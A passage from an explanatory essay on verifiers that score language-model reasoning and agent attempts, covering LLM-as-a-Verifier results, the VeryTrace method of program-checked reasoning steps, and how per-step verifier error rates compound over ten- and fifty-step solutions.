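|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Finer scores broke most of the ties correctly but some incorrectly. Choosing by the coarse scores, with a coin flip for ties, would give the right attempt 56% of the time.

The method also repeats each judgment and separately checks whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form and whether the logs contain errors. On pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, a finer scale raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating each judgment 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The three checks were between 75.2% and 76.4% accurate individually and 78.3% accurate together.

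These gains are useful but modest, and so are the results when the verifier chooses among finished attempts. Choosing among five GPT-5.5 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifier raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 92.1%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On real software bugs, it achieved about a quarter.

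The evidence for judging unfinished work is weaker. Scores rose as successful attempts progressed, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between score and step number. They also rose in failed attempts, with a correlation of 0.77, so a rising score is a poor predictor of whether an attempt will succeed.

Repeating a judgment removes only the errors that vary from one judgment to the next. Suppose a verifier checks 100 wrong steps. For 90 of them, it has a 10% chance of accepting the step each time it judges it. The other 10 contain a kind of mistake that it usually misses, so its chance of accepting each one is 80% each time. If it judges each step once, it accepts 17 on average. A majority vote over nine judgments accepts about 10, nearly all from the second group, and adding more votes doesn't lower that number. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* also reports diminishing returns from repeated judgments and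 attributes them to biases that the judgments share.

### Calculating where possible

Catching errors that a language model makes every time requires a different kind of check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written reasoning into a structured form that a program can partly check. Each step lists the earlier facts it uses. Calculations become expressions that the program evaluates, and many constraints become conditions it can test, such as "the robot is not in cell (2, 3)". A language model judges the remaining deductions one at a time.

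The translation has two stages. A model first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the solution, so it can't leave out a constraint because the solution breaks it. It then translates the solution. If the verifier finds a fault, the proposer receives the step number and a description of the error, and tries again up to five times.

With one Qwen reasoning model in every role, VeryTrace raised the number of AIME problems solved from 25 to 27 out of 30, and success at planning a robot's route from 60% to 89%. Replacing the program's checks with a language model's judgments lowered the AIME score back to 25. The same change lowered route-planning success on the largest maps from 82% to 77%, but raised it on the smallest from 98% to 99%. In stories about family relationships, where there is little to calculate, VeryTrace did no better than a simpler method in which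 the model writes questions to check its own draft.

### Error rates over ten and fifty steps

Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier separately on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, which has 207 flawed and 193 flawless solutions. The verifier accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the flawless ones, which matches 20 wrong acceptances and 22 wrong rejections. These rates are for whole solutions, not single steps.

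The flawless solutions average 5.1 steps. If the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct step and its errors are independent, r is about 2.3% per step. The verifier would then wrongly reject 21% of flawless ten-step solutions and 69% of flawless fifty-step ones, by the (1 − r)^D formula. With only 193 solutions, the fifty-step figure could plausibly be from 54% to 83%. Mistaking 11.4% for the per-step rate would give 70% and 99.8% instead.

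In a search that retries each rejected step, these wrong rejections would mostly lead to extra proposals, and wrong acceptances would matter more. A flawed solution is accepted only if the verifier accepts the wrong step and everything else. If each flawed solution has one wrong step, the verifier accepts that step about 11% of the time. The table applies this rate to a search that accepts steps one by one and never goes back.

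| Per-step chance p | 10 steps, no verifier | 10 steps, with verifier | 50 steps, no verifier | 50 steps, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% | 61% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 89% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 35% | Practically 0% | 0.6% |

A verifier with these error rates would be good enough for a fifty-step solution if the proposer is right 99% of the time, but not if it is right half the time. With the weaker proposer, far more wrong steps reach the verifier, and one in nine gets through.

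The table is probably optimistic. It assumes that each verdict is independent and that a sound step can always be completed. The error rates also come from grade-school problems and from solutions that existed before any search. Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs typically did worse on problems harder than those they were trained on, though VeryTrace's calculations may suffer less from this. A proposer that keeps trying until the verifier accepts a step will also sometimes propose a mistake that the verifier overlooks.
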